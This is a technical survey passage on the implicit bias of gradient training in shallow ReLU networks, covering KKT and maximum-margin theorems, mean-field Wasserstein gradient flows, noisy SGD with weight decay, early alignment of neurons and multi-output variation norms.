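Two neurons that bend at the same place but face opposite ways differ by a linear function, because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. Under the two new conditions, η must be the same for both, so the two columns of the table would have to match. A neuron that is on at every training point, like those with the outer bends, would have η = 0 and could not be active.

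In classification experiments by Drabik and colleagues, which used the Adam optimizer and 60 random starts in each setting, training with the skip connection consistently reached or closely approached the global minimum. Without the skip connection, the best runs did too, but the average run typically ended well above the minimum.

With the linear term, the network is no longer homogeneous, because multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the ReLU part of the output by c² but the linear term only by c. Lyu and Li's theorem therefore doesn't apply. The theorem that training without a penalty leads to a KKT point and the theorem that KKT points are optimal thus cover different networks. The second theorem is also limited to a single input.

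### Simple networks without global optimality

For some kinds of data, the KKT conditions limit a network's complexity even if its norm isn't minimal. *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Safran, Vardi and Lee, 2022) studies one-input networks trained on labels from a smaller network with r neurons. With high probability, gradient flow converges in direction to a network that classifies the training data perfectly and has at most a constant times r linear pieces.

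Drabik and colleagues restate the bound as 32r + 67 pieces, where r is now the number of label switches. For five switches this allows 227 pieces, while the minimal-norm function has five. The bound is loose, but it doesn't depend on the width or the number of data points. Ten thousand points on the line give 20,000 on-off patterns, so for five switches the bound is far stronger than a limit of one direction per pattern.

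High-dimensional data can lead to a different kind of simplicity, in which the first-layer weights have low rank. When there are many more dimensions than data points, the inputs are often nearly orthogonal, meaning their inner products are small compared with their squared lengths. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2022) studies such data with leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope where a ReLU is flat. It proves that gradient flow converges in direction to a true maximum-margin solution, not just a KKT point. The first-layer weight matrix of this solution has rank at most two, so all its neuron directions lie in one plane.

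A plane contains infinitely many directions, so the rank alone doesn't limit the effective width. The boundary between the two classes is linear, so the network separates them as a linear classifier would, however many neurons remain active. Listing its neuron directions would make the classification look more complicated than it is.

These results are for gradient flow, and Lyu and Li's theorem covers ordinary gradient descent steps only for smooth networks. Kou, Chen and Gu (2023) studied gradient descent on nearly orthogonal data in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*. They measured complexity by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values of the weight matrix divided by the largest squared singular value. For leaky ReLUs, the stable rank tends to 1, so nearly all of the first layer's weight ends up along a single line. For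 ordinary ReLUs, they proved only that it stays below a constant.

Kou and colleagues also showed that all training points approach the same normalized margin. For one-dimensional data, by contrast, the minimal-norm classifier depends only on the points next to a change in label.

### Covering all directions

A KKT point can be suboptimal only if a better direction is missing, so one remedy is to have neurons close to every direction. Ji and Telgarsky prove a result of this kind for finite networks whose neurons compute max(0, w·x)² and have fixed output signs. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1 and, at some time during training, every direction on the sphere has a neuron of each sign within ε of it, and every neuron is within ε of its own final direction. Then the limiting normalized margin is within 4ε of the largest that a network of any width could achieve.

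This condition is hard to meet. For ε = 0.1, a network with two inputs needs about 32 neurons of each sign to cover the circle, and one with ten inputs needs billions to cover the sphere. The final directions must also stay spread over the whole sphere, to within 2ε, so a finite network whose neurons all gather around a few directions cannot satisfy the condition. Ji and Telgarsky note that in the infinite-width limit, the covering condition holds for every ε as long as the directions converge.

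## Infinite width: when training finds the global maximum margin

A finite network can converge to a poor KKT point because none of its neurons points in a better direction, but an infinitely wide network can start with neurons in every direction. Chizat and Bach proved that gradient flow from such a start reaches the largest possible F1 margin if the flow converges and the activation function is smooth. The smoothness condition matters for the rest of the four-premise argument because a maximum-margin network with a smooth activation can keep infinitely many neuron directions. Theorems about regression do give finitely many directions, but they require noise, weight decay and a sequence of limits.

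### A cloud of neurons moving downhill

We can treat each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its weights, a and w, so a network of width m is a cloud of m points. If the sum of the neurons' outputs is multiplied by 1/m, the network's output is their average, which depends only on the distribution of the points. In the mean-field limit, as m goes to infinity, the cloud can approach a continuous distribution μ.

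Gradient flow moves all the points at once. Where a neuron goes depends on its own position and on the network's current errors, which are the same for every neuron. At each moment, then, all the neurons slide down one shared landscape, and their movement changes the errors and so reshapes the landscape. Bach and Chizat write this as

∂μ/∂t = div(μ∇J),

where J(w) is the rate at which the loss would change if one added a little weight at position w. The same equation describes a fluid that flows downhill without gaining or losing any substance.

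Theorists call this a Wasserstein gradient flow. The Wasserstein distance between two clouds is the root-mean-square distance that the neurons must travel to turn one cloud into the other, under the pairing that makes this distance smallest. If one cloud has neurons at 0 and 3 and the other has them at 1 and 4, the best pairing moves each neuron by 1, so the distance is 1. The flow is steepest descent with step length measured by the Wasserstein distance.

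Mixing two clouds in equal parts averages their functions, so a loss that is convex in the network's outputs is also convex in μ. There would therefore be no bad local minima if training could shift weight directly from any position to any other, but neurons have to move continuously. Chizat and Bach note that a cloud that starts at a single point stays at a single point, even if the best solution needs two points.

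Over any fixed training time, a wide enough finite network stays close to the infinite one. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) proves that if a sequence of starting clouds converges, the trained clouds converge too, uniformly up to any fixed time T. However, the known bounds on the gap grow exponentially with T, so they are of little use for estimating how wide a network must be for long training.

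### From a KKT point to the global maximum

Chizat and Bach's theorem for classification has four main hypotheses:

- The network is homogeneous with L = 2, its output is a smooth enough function of the parameters, and every neuron has a counterpart with the opposite output.
- The loss has an exponential tail, like the logistic loss.
- The initial cloud has weight in every region of directions. Gaussian random weights satisfy this.
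- The distribution of weight over directions converges as training goes on (after dividing by the total weight), and so do the relative weights of the training points in the gradient.

The limit then has the largest F1 margin that any network can achieve. Lyu and Li's theorem for finite networks guarantees only a KKT point. Chizat and Bach also prove a version for finite networks, in which the margin approaches the maximum as width and training time go to infinity, in either order.

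The proof relies on how fast neurons grow. With the exponential loss, let pᵢ be training point i's share of the total loss, and for a unit direction u let

g(u) = Σ pᵢyᵢσ(u·xᵢ).

Up to a constant factor, this is the certificate η from the KKT conditions. The squared size of a balanced neuron along u grows exponentially at a rate proportional to g(u) if its output weight is positive, and to −g(u) if the weight is negative. (Time here is measured along gradient flow on the logarithm of the loss, which follows the same path as gradient flow on the loss but at a different speed.) Neurons also turn toward directions where they would grow faster.

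The earlier two-neuron network got stuck with one active neuron along (0, 1). The certificate was 1 there but about 2.06 along (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), where the network had no neurons. If it had neurons there with positive output weights, their weight would grow by a factor of about K^2.06 while the weight along (0, 1) grew by a factor of K. They would eventually hold most of the weight, however small their initial share.

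Chizat and Bach turn this into a proof by comparing growth rates. They take a region of directions where the limiting certificate is close to its maximum, with a boundary chosen so that the certificate increases going inward. Late in training, neurons can then enter the region but not leave it. The region always contains neurons, because a smooth flow stretches and squeezes the initial cloud without opening holes in it. Its weight therefore grows exponentially faster than the weight in directions with clearly lower values, whose share of the total goes to zero. In the limit, all the weight is where the certificate is largest, and the points with the smallest margin dominate the loss. These are the two conditions for a global maximum.

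### A maximum margin with infinitely many directions

The growth argument needs a smooth activation to keep gaps from opening in the cloud of neurons. With ReLUs, a neuron's velocity jumps when its bend crosses a training point, so two neighbouring neurons on either side of that jump can immediately move apart and leave a gap. The theorem therefore covers squared ReLUs, max(0, w·x)², but not ordinary ReLUs.

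The proof that every minimal-norm network has finitely many atoms requires a piecewise linear activation, which the squared ReLU is not. A small example shows that the difference is real. Take one input, a bias, and two training points at x = −1 and x = 1, both with label +1. A squared-ReLU neuron with slope w and bias b that is on at both points has outputs that add up to

(b − w)² + (b + w)² = 2(w² + b²).

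The sum depends on the neuron's size but not its direction. The neurons start spread evenly over all directions, half with positive output and half with negative. By symmetry, both training points always have the same weight in the gradient, so the flow can be solved exactly. Positive neurons that are on at both points never turn, and all grow at the same rate. Those that are on at only one point turn toward (1, 1) or (−1, 1), the ends of the arc of directions that are on at both. All other neurons stay where they are or shrink, and their share vanishes.

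In the limit, half of the weight is spread evenly over a quarter circle of directions and a quarter sits at each end. The theorem's hypotheses all hold, and the network has the largest possible margin, yet its effective width is infinite. A single constant neuron would achieve the same margin with the same norm, as expected from the representer theorem, but training doesn't converge to it. With ordinary ReLUs, the constant neuron would be the only minimal-norm solution for these two points.

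So for squared ReLUs, the theorem establishes the first two premises of the argument, given convergence, while the third can fail.

Chizat and Bach also have a partial result for ordinary ReLUs. It replaces the finite training set with a continuous distribution of inputs, with a gap between the two classes, and starts every neuron balanced. It also assumes that the certificate and its slopes converge uniformly, which they call arguably too strong. This assumption can't hold for a finite training set, because it rules out limits in which only separate data points carry weight, and a finite set allows no others. A continuous distribution also removes the bound on the number of atoms, so even this result doesn't combine with the finiteness theorems.

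### Convergence and speed

Chizat and Bach leave open whether the flow converges in their setting. The survey *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) gives a theorem for regression that also leaves this open. For two-layer ReLU networks trained on squared error, if the initial cloud has a density and the flow converges, the limit is a global minimum. The survey adds that global convergence for large networks in general remains poorly understood.

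The theorem also doesn't bound the time needed, even at infinite width. In the two-point ReLU example, suppose the neurons along each of the two better directions have 1% as much weight as the neuron along (0, 1) when the margin reaches 1. They catch up only after the weight along (0, 1) has grown about 77-fold. By then the exponential loss is below 10⁻³³, which training could reach only by increasing the step size as the loss falls. A wide random start would normally avoid this delay, since neurons along the better directions grow fastest from the beginning.

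Chizat and Bach do obtain a rate when they freeze the directions and train only the sizes. With suitable steps, the best margin found in t steps is within about log(t)/√t of the best margin available with those directions. However, covering all directions in advance can take a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the input dimension. More recently, *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* (2026) proved polynomial rates for infinitely wide ReLU networks whose neurons move freely. These rates apply only to squared error with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, and only once training is near the solution. The target can be a continuum of neurons, whereas earlier local guarantees covered sparse targets.

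### Training both layers or only the output layer

Chizat and Bach ran their experiments with ordinary ReLUs, which their main theorem doesn't cover. They drew inputs from nine discs on a three-by-three grid and gave each disc a random class. In higher-dimensional versions, the coordinates beyond the first two were uniform noise. They then trained networks of 1,000 neurons, updating either both layers or only the output layer.

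These labels depend on only two input coordinates. Chizat and Bach prove a bound on the test error that grows with a power of R/Δ, where R is the size of the inputs and Δ is the distance between the classes after the best projection onto a few dimensions. With 15 input coordinates, the power is just over 2.5 for the F1 classifier, which can use the two-dimensional projection, and just over 9 for the kernel classifier, which results from training only the output layer. In their experiments, training both layers likewise gave lower test error than training only the output layer, both when they varied the number of examples with 15 coordinates and when they varied the number of coordinates with 256 examples.

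They also plotted the F1 margin after training for networks of different widths, to illustrate the finite-width result. There is no known efficient way to compute the largest F1 margin in high dimension, so such a plot can show the margin levelling off but not how far it is from the maximum.

Another run started with very large weights (standard deviation 40) and a correspondingly small step size. The network began in the kernel regime, and its decision boundary approached that of the maximum-margin classifier for the kernel at initialization. Much later, the network moved to the F1 solution. Stopping this run as soon as it classified the training data correctly would have produced a kernel classifier.

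Bach and Chizat tested how much width is enough, using data generated by a smaller ReLU network. With two inputs and four generating neurons, a network of five neurons could miss the solution, even though four are enough to represent it. With 20 neurons, training found the global optimum, and with 100 or 1,000, all the learned neurons converged to the generating ones. With 100 inputs and ten generating neurons, the success rate over 30 runs rose quickly toward 1 as the width increased beyond ten. A moderate width was therefore enough in these experiments, although the theorem assumes an infinite one. But the data came from a network with few neurons, so the experiments don't show what happens when the target can't be represented by such a network.

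### Regression with noise and weight decay

Adding noise to training solves the problem of convergence. In noisy stochastic gradient descent, each step follows the gradient on a random example, applies weight decay and adds a small Gaussian kick to every parameter. The size of the kicks depends on a temperature, 1/β. In the mean-field limit, the cloud then descends the free energy

½ · (mean squared error) + ½λ · (mean squared size of the neurons) − (1/β) · (entropy of the cloud).

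Entropy, which measures how spread out the cloud is, makes the free energy strictly convex, so it has a single minimum. For bounded, smooth neurons, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen proved in 2018 that the cloud converges to this minimum. The starting cloud needs a density and thin tails but doesn't have to cover every direction, because the noise carries neurons everywhere.

Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2021), in *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks*, used this to study networks with one input. They proved that as the noise goes to zero, the trained function becomes piecewise linear, with at most three bends between neighbouring training inputs. Each neuron that bends between two neighbouring inputs is active either to the right or to the left of its bend. In the limit, each of these two kinds can bend at one point inside the interval or at both ends,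 so three bends occur only when one kind bends inside and the other bends at both ends.

So the number of bends depends on the number of data points, not the number of neurons, but it needn't be the smallest possible. In one of the paper's simulations, a network of 1,000 neurons used two bends when one would have fitted the data. That run used no noise or weight decay, so it illustrates the behaviour outside the theorem's conditions.

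The theorem takes several limits in a fixed order: first infinite width and infinitely small steps, then infinite time, then a limit that restores the ReLU from a smooth approximation, and finally zero noise. Some of these limits can't be swapped, and Shevchenko and colleagues say that a direct proof without noise appears difficult. Their bound on the error at finite width grows exponentially with training time and shrinks only as one over the square root of the width. Guaranteeing the same accuracy for twice as long therefore requires roughly squaring the width.

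### Why the directions are discrete only in the limit

A distribution with an atom has entropy minus infinity, so its free energy is infinite at every positive noise level. The trained distribution of neurons must therefore have a smooth density. The noise would immediately scatter any neurons that sat at the same point.

The density has an explicit form, which is easiest to read in terms of the certificate. For a neuron with output weight a and input weights w along u, it is proportional to

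exp( −βλ [ ½(a² + ‖w‖²) − a‖w‖η(u) ] ), where the certificate η has the weights pᵢ = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/(nλ).

The bracket is the weight decay penalty a neuron adds minus the amount by which it reduces the error. When η(u) is between −1 and 1, the penalty is larger, so neurons along u stay near zero. Their typical size is about 1/√(βλ(1 − |η(u)|)), which shrinks as the noise falls. Neurons can keep a substantial size only where |η(u)| approaches 1.

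When βλ = 10,000, the typical size is about 0.014 along a direction with η = 0.5 and about 1 along one with η = 0.9999. If η peaks at the second direction, inside a region of constant activation pattern, turning 0.8° away from it doubles 1 − η and reduces the typical size to about 0.7. The active neurons thus form a narrow band of directions, which narrows further as the noise falls. In the limit, |η| is at most 1 everywhere, and weight remains only in directions where η = ±1. For ReLUs and finite data, there are finitely many such directions.

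These conditions also guarantee that a solution is a global minimum of squared error plus weight decay. So the noise leads training to the minimum, and the shape of the ReLU makes that minimum sparse.

### At most 2P − 1 directions

Liang and colleagues prove the result for any number of inputs. Let P be the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups. For ten points in the plane, P is 46, as counted earlier. In the zero-noise limit, the neurons lie along at most 2P − 1 directions, one fewer than de Dios and Bruna's bound for minimal-norm networks.

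The theorem holds for any distinct training inputs and any positive strength of weight decay, but unlike the one-input theorem, it doesn't let that strength go to zero. It therefore describes networks that trade accuracy against size, not networks that fit the data exactly. It also assumes that the trained clouds converge in Wasserstein distance as the noise vanishes. Liang and colleagues could prove only a weaker form of convergence, along some sequence of noise levels.

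They also prove that no two learned directions have the same activation pattern, that one can't turn one direction's pattern into another's just by moving some training points onto the bend, and that each direction is on for at least one training point. These conditions rule out some redundancy, but two neurons can still be on at almost the same inputs, differing at one point out of ten thousand. The data also may not require every neuron. The three-atom network for x = ±√3 satisfies the conditions, yet one can remove its constant neuron and enlarge the other two without changing the fit or the norm.

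Liang and colleagues work out where the bends can be for two opposite points with equal targets. With inputs at x = ±2, the only possible bends are at x = ±½, away from the data points. The two neurons of the minimal-norm fit bend at these same locations.

This is the most complete result so far for the four-premise argument, though it concerns regression and so has no margin to maximize. Noisy training that reaches a global minimum replaces the first premise. Weight decay provides the link to the variation norm that the second premise needs, and the finite list of directions is the third premise. The result holds in the limit of infinite width, infinite time and vanishing noise.

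The simulations suggest that less extreme conditions are enough. Liang and colleagues trained a network on nine data points in the plane, for which the theorem allows up to 73 directions. After two million steps, they discarded neurons with input weights smaller than 10⁻⁸ and grouped the rest by angle. The neurons in each group agreed in direction to within 0.045°. In separate runs with noise, the trained function was smooth at high noise levels and approached a piecewise linear one as the noise fell.

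The nine-point run, however, had no added noise, and its initial weights had a standard deviation of only 0.001. When initial weights are that small, neurons can gather around a few directions early in training, before the network has fitted the data. So the tight groups are consistent with the theorem, but they may have formed because the initial weights were small.

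## How neurons gather around a few directions during training

When a network starts with very small weights, its neurons can line up along a few directions while its output is still close to zero. The network has not fitted any data yet, so neither a large margin nor a small norm can explain the alignment. Condensation is any gathering of neurons around a few directions, and early alignment is condensation that happens before the network fits the data. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) first described early alignment in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, using heuristic arguments for infinitesimally small starting weights.

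### Neurons turn before they grow

Suppose gradient flow minimizes half the mean squared error. A neuron with input weights w and output weight a then obeys

dw/dt = a·D(w) and da/dt = w·D(w),

where D(w) is 1/n times the sum of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))xᵢ over the data points that turn the neuron on. Neurons influence one another only through the errors yᵢ − f(xᵢ). While f is near zero, the errors are just the targets yᵢ, so each neuron moves as if the others weren't there. Its direction u climbs the function

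G(u) = (1/n) Σ yᵢσ(u·xᵢ)

if a is positive, and descends it if a is negative.

G has the same form as the dual certificate η, but weights each data point by its target instead of its remaining error. By the one-peak argument from the finiteness proof, a neuron's direction can stop changing inside a region of constant activation pattern only at D/‖D‖ or −D/‖D‖.

A neuron's turning speed depends on the ratio of a to ‖w‖, not on their sizes. Its weights grow exponentially, so a neuron that starts with weights of size α takes time proportional to log(1/α) to affect the output. If α is small enough, the neuron has finished turning by then.

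For example, suppose D has length 1 and a neuron starts perpendicular to it with a = ‖w‖ = 0.001. As long as the neuron's activation pattern stays the same, a grows as 0.001·cosh t, and the tangent of the neuron's angle to D is 1/sinh t. At t = 5 the neuron is within 0.8° of D, but |a|‖w‖ is still only 0.0055. If this growth continued, |a|‖w‖ would reach 1 at about t = 7.6. A neuron that starts with a = ‖w‖ = 1 has |a|‖w‖ = 1 before it starts to turn.

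Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, turned the heuristic into a theorem. If the starting weights are below a threshold, then after a time proportional to log(1/α) the weights are still small, and each neuron covered by the theorem is either off at every data point or aligned with a local maximum of G (a local minimum if a is negative). The threshold depends on the data but not on the width, so the theorem also holds for infinitely wide networks. It assumes that G has no saddle points, which is always true for one input and a bias. It leaves out neurons that start almost exactly opposite to the direction they are pulled toward, because these can take arbitrarily long to turn.

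### How many directions remain

Each activation pattern has at most one stationary direction, and most have none because the candidate direction lies outside that pattern's region. No general theory predicts the total number of stationary directions, but Boursier and Flammarion note that nearly all studies that followed training from start to finish found one or two. The exception found four, for data in which the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign.

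Suppose the two points from the earlier example of a poor KKT point, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both have target 1, and the neurons have positive output weights and random initial directions. About 84% of the neurons are initially active at exactly one of the points and turn toward that point. Another 8% are active at both points and turn toward (0, 1). The remaining 8% are active at neither and never move.

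That leaves three directions, but unequal growth then reduces them to two. A neuron aligned with direction u grows in size like exp(2G(u)t), where G is about 0.52 along either data point and 0.25 along (0, 1). By the time the neurons along the data points have grown a million-fold, those along (0, 1) have grown only about 800-fold. If all of them started at a millionth of the size needed to fit the data, the network fits the data while the neurons along (0, 1) are still too small to matter. The two remaining directions are also those of the minimal-norm fit, although nothing in training minimized the norm.

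Early alignment doesn't generally produce the same directions as a margin or norm problem. G weights every data point by its target, whereas the certificate of a maximum-margin network gives weight only to the points with the smallest margin.

### Symmetric data and the division of labour

The difference is easy to see on symmetric data, in which every point x with label y has a mirror image −x with label −y. A neuron without a bias is active on exactly one point of each pair, and either point would pull it in the same direction, since (−y)(−x) = yx. D is therefore the same vector for every neuron, and G is linear on the whole sphere, with one maximum and one minimum. Neurons with positive output weights all turn toward D, and those with negative output weights all turn toward −D, no matter how many data points there are. Lyu and colleagues (2021) analysed the whole course of training on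 linearly separable data with this symmetry.

For example, if the data are the points (1, 1) and (1, −3) with label +1, together with their mirror images, then D points along (1, −1), 45° from the maximum-margin direction (1, 0) of a linear classifier. A neuron along D outputs zero at (1, 1), so some neurons must turn again before the network can classify that point. The early directions can therefore still change later in training.

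Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, use the same cancellation to follow neurons until the network fits its target. The target is a linear function with Gaussian inputs, which two neurons pointing in opposite directions can represent exactly. Networks with four or more neurons have infinitely many other exact fits. For example, x₁ equals σ(x₁) − σ(−x₁), which has norm 2, but it is also the sum of two such pairs along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which has norm 2.83. Training that started at either network would stay there, because every error is zero.

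However, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with one example per step brings every neuron close to one of the target's two directions when the weights start small. Tsikouras and colleagues prove this for training on a fixed data set with no penalty on the weights. The network can reach any desired accuracy, but the neurons' starting sizes must shrink with the fourth power of the permitted error. In a run with 1,000 neurons and two inputs, all neurons stayed within 2.9° of their final directions from step 4,340 on, but the loss did not fall below one millionth until step 6,440.

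The starting weights also determine each neuron's share of the learned direction. For a neuron with input weights w and positive output weight a, let v be the direction that w turns toward. While the network's output is near zero, a + w·v grows at the same exponential rate for every such neuron, a − w·v decays, and the rest of w hardly changes. Once a neuron has aligned with v, its size is therefore proportional to the square of its initial a + w·v. If two neurons start with the same a and with |w| = a, one at 30° to v and the other at 90°, they end up with 78% and 22% of their combined size.

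These shares barely change while the network fits the data. Tsikouras and colleagues compared predicted and actual shares in 20 runs at each of three widths: 4, 16 and 64 neurons. The correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and actual shares was at least 0.948 at every width, and the median error was below about 9%.

The aligned networks have the smallest norm among exact fits. The norm doesn't depend on how the total weight in a direction is split among the neurons that share it, so the random starting weights determine the split. A neuron with most of the weight in a direction therefore needn't have a different function from one with little of it.

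### Orthogonal inputs: one neuron after another

When the inputs are orthogonal unit vectors, the gradient from one data point doesn't change a neuron's input at the others, and the whole course of training can be worked out. If a neuron has a positive output weight, then at each point where it starts active, its input w·xᵢ rises if the target is positive and falls until the neuron switches off if the target is negative. The neuron stays inactive at points where it starts inactive. It therefore turns toward the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the positive-target points where it started active. Neurons with negative output weights behave the same way with the signs of the targets reversed.

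Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) considered networks wide enough to have one neuron that is initially active at every input with a positive target and another that is initially active at every input with a negative target. These two neurons grow fastest and fit all the data. As the starting weights go to zero, the trained network has neurons in only two directions and the least possible norm. With 32 positive targets, for example, a random neuron has about a one in 8.6 billion chance of having the right sign and being active at all 32 inputs. The required number of neurons therefore grows exponentially with the number of data points.

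*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training at realistic widths. A random neuron is active at only about half of the points whose targets have its sign. The first neuron to become large fits the points where it is active, and their errors vanish. The neurons that are still small then turn toward the remaining points, keeping the growth they have already accumulated. After a long plateau, another neuron becomes large, and the process repeats. In the limit of small starting weights, training jumps between saddle points of the loss, and each jump adds one neuron. The order and timing of the jumps can be computed from the data and the starting weights without training the network. With six neurons and 64 data points, the loss dropped at the predicted times.

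A network of modest width is enough to fit the data. Each neuron can fit a given point with probability ¼, since it must have the right sign and be active at that point. With 64 points and 31 neurons, the chance that at least one point has no suitable neuron is below 1%.

The result is sparse, but its norm isn't minimal. Suppose there are 32 positive targets, all equal to 1, and each new neuron fits exactly half of those that remain, until the last two points get one neuron each. A neuron that fits k such points has size √k, so the total is

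√16 + √8 + √4 + √2 + 1 + 1 ≈ 12.2.

A single neuron of size √32 ≈ 5.7 could fit all 32 points, while using a separate neuron for each point would bring the total size to 32. Town and colleagues prove that, for large data sets with targets of equal magnitude, the final norm is very likely at most five times the minimum, so it grows at the optimal rate, √n. However, they cite a result that networks of less than exponential width very probably do not reach the minimum itself.

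Nothing corrects this later, because gradient flow in regression without a penalty stops once all errors are zero.

Gradient descent reaches the exact minimal-norm fit only when the data are exactly orthogonal. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, studied networks of one or two neurons with fixed output weights, trained on random inputs in very high dimension, which are only nearly orthogonal. Gradient descent ends close to the minimal-norm fit but not at it. With n data points and d independent inputs of unit variance, the distance is of order √(n/d), and they prove a matching lower bound. These networks are too narrow to show condensation.

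### Too few directions to fit the data

Alignment can also remove directions that the network needs. Boursier and Flammarion prove this for a family of three-point data sets, such as inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with targets 1, 0.1 and 1. Two neurons can fit these points exactly with σ(1.056x + 0.05) + σ(−1.056x + 0.05).

Appending a 1 for the bias turns the inputs into (−0.9, 1), (0, 1) and (0.9, 1), and the angle between any two of these vectors is less than 90°. A neuron that is active at one point is therefore pulled until it is active at all three. Neurons with positive output weights have only one stationary direction, (0, 1), where a neuron's output is the same for every input. They all gather there and then behave as one linear unit, and the best linear fit to these data is the constant 0.7.

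The remaining errors are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. Their sum is zero, and so is their weighted sum with the inputs, so the gradient is zero for neurons that are on at all three points. It is also zero for neurons that are off at all three. A new neuron that computes σ(x) with a positive output weight would lower the loss, but no such neuron is left. Neurons with negative output weights remain, but they cannot lower the loss whichever direction they point in. Training stops with an effective width of 1 and a mean squared error of 0.18.

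Extra width doesn't help, because the threshold for the starting weights doesn't depend on width. The global convergence theorems for infinitely wide networks don't apply here, because they assume a smooth activation or infinitely many data points. Larger starting weights avoid the trap, but if they are large enough for the kernel regime, the neurons hardly turn.

### Weight decay after a large start

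Condensation can also happen long after the network has fit the data. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* studies a network that starts in the kernel regime and trains with weight decay. The main run used 200 neurons, a penalty strength of λ = 0.001 and four data points generated by two neurons. At the start, the sizes of the 200 neurons added up to roughly seven times the total for those two.

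The network first fits the data while its neurons barely change direction. The data loss reached its minimum at epoch 447 (each epoch is a single step here), when the directions were still widely scattered. Small errors remain because weight decay keeps shrinking the outputs. These errors, which drive the rest of training, settle near −λK⁻¹y (output minus target), where K is the matrix of kernel values on the data.

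Then the neurons shrink, and K shrinks with them because it depends on the weights. At first K shrinks by the factor exp(−2λt), so the errors grow by exp(2λt). The certificate η, computed from the errors, grows at the same rate, and to a first approximation its peaks rise without moving. With the run's step size of 0.1, η initially doubles about every 3,500 steps. A neuron stops shrinking when η reaches ±1 at its direction, because the pull of the errors then balances weight decay. The sizes had nearly settled by epoch 16,000, but the directions were still spread out.

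In the third stage, the neurons move closer to the peaks in direction. If a peak has height 1 and lies inside a region of constant activation pattern, the paper's equations imply that the angle between it and a nearby neuron shrinks at the rate λ, or by a factor of e every 10,000 steps. By epoch 80,000, the neurons that were active on at least one data point had formed tight groups, two of which were dominant, and the learned function was close to the target. The neurons that were inactive on every data point stayed scattered as they shrank toward zero.

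When the researchers repeated the run without weight decay, the network again fitted the data quickly, but its neurons never condensed. A third run, with small starting weights and no weight decay, also produced two dominant groups. It fitted the data more slowly and left some small neurons scattered.

The paper's theorems describe the stages separately, under assumptions such as fixed activation patterns and slowly moving peaks. They don't prove that training reaches a global minimum. In further runs on targets with three bends, the neurons also condensed, but into more directions than the targets had, so the groups don't reliably identify the neurons that generated the data.

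### Label noise and large steps

Noise can replace an explicit penalty, as label noise does in the result described earlier. De Dios and Bruna point out that the penalty from label noise stays the same when all inputs shift by a constant, unlike the variation norm with penalized biases. Their finiteness theorem covers global minimizers of this penalty, but the result on training with label noise leads only to local ones.

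Ordinary SGD already has this kind of noise. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023) show in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that a step on one random example is the same as a step on the whole data set with randomly perturbed labels. The variance of the perturbation is proportional to the current loss, so the noise normally fades as the network fits the data. With large steps, the weights can bounce between the sides of a valley of the loss surface, which stops the loss from falling and keeps the noise going.

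One experiment trained 100 neurons on 12 points with one input each, raising the step size gradually and then lowering it. Lowering the step size halfway through training, instead of after 2% of it, produced a function with far fewer bends. With even larger steps, the network could no longer fit all the points. The function became simpler because neurons were off at the data points. Their weights had not gone to zero, so counting neurons with nonzero weights would not have shown the change.

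The explanation is still a conjecture for ReLU networks. The evidence that noise is essential comes from a simpler model, similar to the earlier one with squared coefficients, in which gradient descent with large steps on the whole data set generally failed to find the sparsest solution.

### Which sparsity the theorems explain

The norm theorems best explain the groups of neurons that depend on a penalty. In the 200-neuron experiment, the groups were absent without weight decay. With it, they formed where the certificate reached ±1, as the optimality conditions require. The theorems also best explain the experiments with one-dimensional inputs in which sparsity depended on penalizing the biases, and training with noise and weight decay in the infinite-width limit.

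Neurons can also form groups through early alignment, which happens when training starts from small weights, before the network fits the data. Early alignment accounts for the 20-neuron network of Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, whose neurons reached the three true directions without any penalty. It is also the most likely reason that Boursier and Flammarion's earlier networks, which started from small weights, were sparse whether or not weight decay included the biases. For the nine-point run of Liang and colleagues, recording the angles before the fit or repeating the run with larger starting weights would help to separate the two causes.

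For classification, the KKT conditions give only a loose bound on the number of directions, and the bound holds only in a limit that training approaches very slowly. If a classifier's neurons form only a few tight groups soon after it fits the data, those groups probably formed during alignment. Margin maximization can still change their directions later if training continues long enough.

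## Several outputs, more layers and other optimizers

The networks discussed so far have one output and one hidden layer, and most of the theorems assume gradient descent. Practical networks have many outputs and layers and are usually trained with Adam or a related optimizer. With more outputs or layers, at least one minimal-norm solution is still guaranteed to use finitely many neurons, but it is no longer guaranteed that all of them do. Changing the optimizer can change which solutions training favours.

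### Several outputs

In a network with D outputs, each neuron has a vector v of D output weights instead of a single number a. The same algebra turns weight decay into a path norm, with the length of v in place of |a|, so the smallest penalty for a neuron is ‖v‖‖w‖. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) defines the variation norm of a multi-output function as the smallest sum of the ‖vⱼ‖ over all networks that represent the function with input weight vectors of unit length.

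This norm is smaller when one neuron contributes to several outputs than when each output has its own neuron. A neuron that contributes 1 to each of four outputs has ‖v‖ = √4 = 2, whereas four separate neurons with the same direction would have a total norm of 4. Shenouda and colleagues prove that sharing a neuron also lowers the regularized loss when the directions differ slightly. Replacing two neurons of size 1 that contribute to different outputs with one that contributes to both lowers the norm by 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59. The replacement lowers the regularized loss as long as it raises the data loss by less than λ times that amount.

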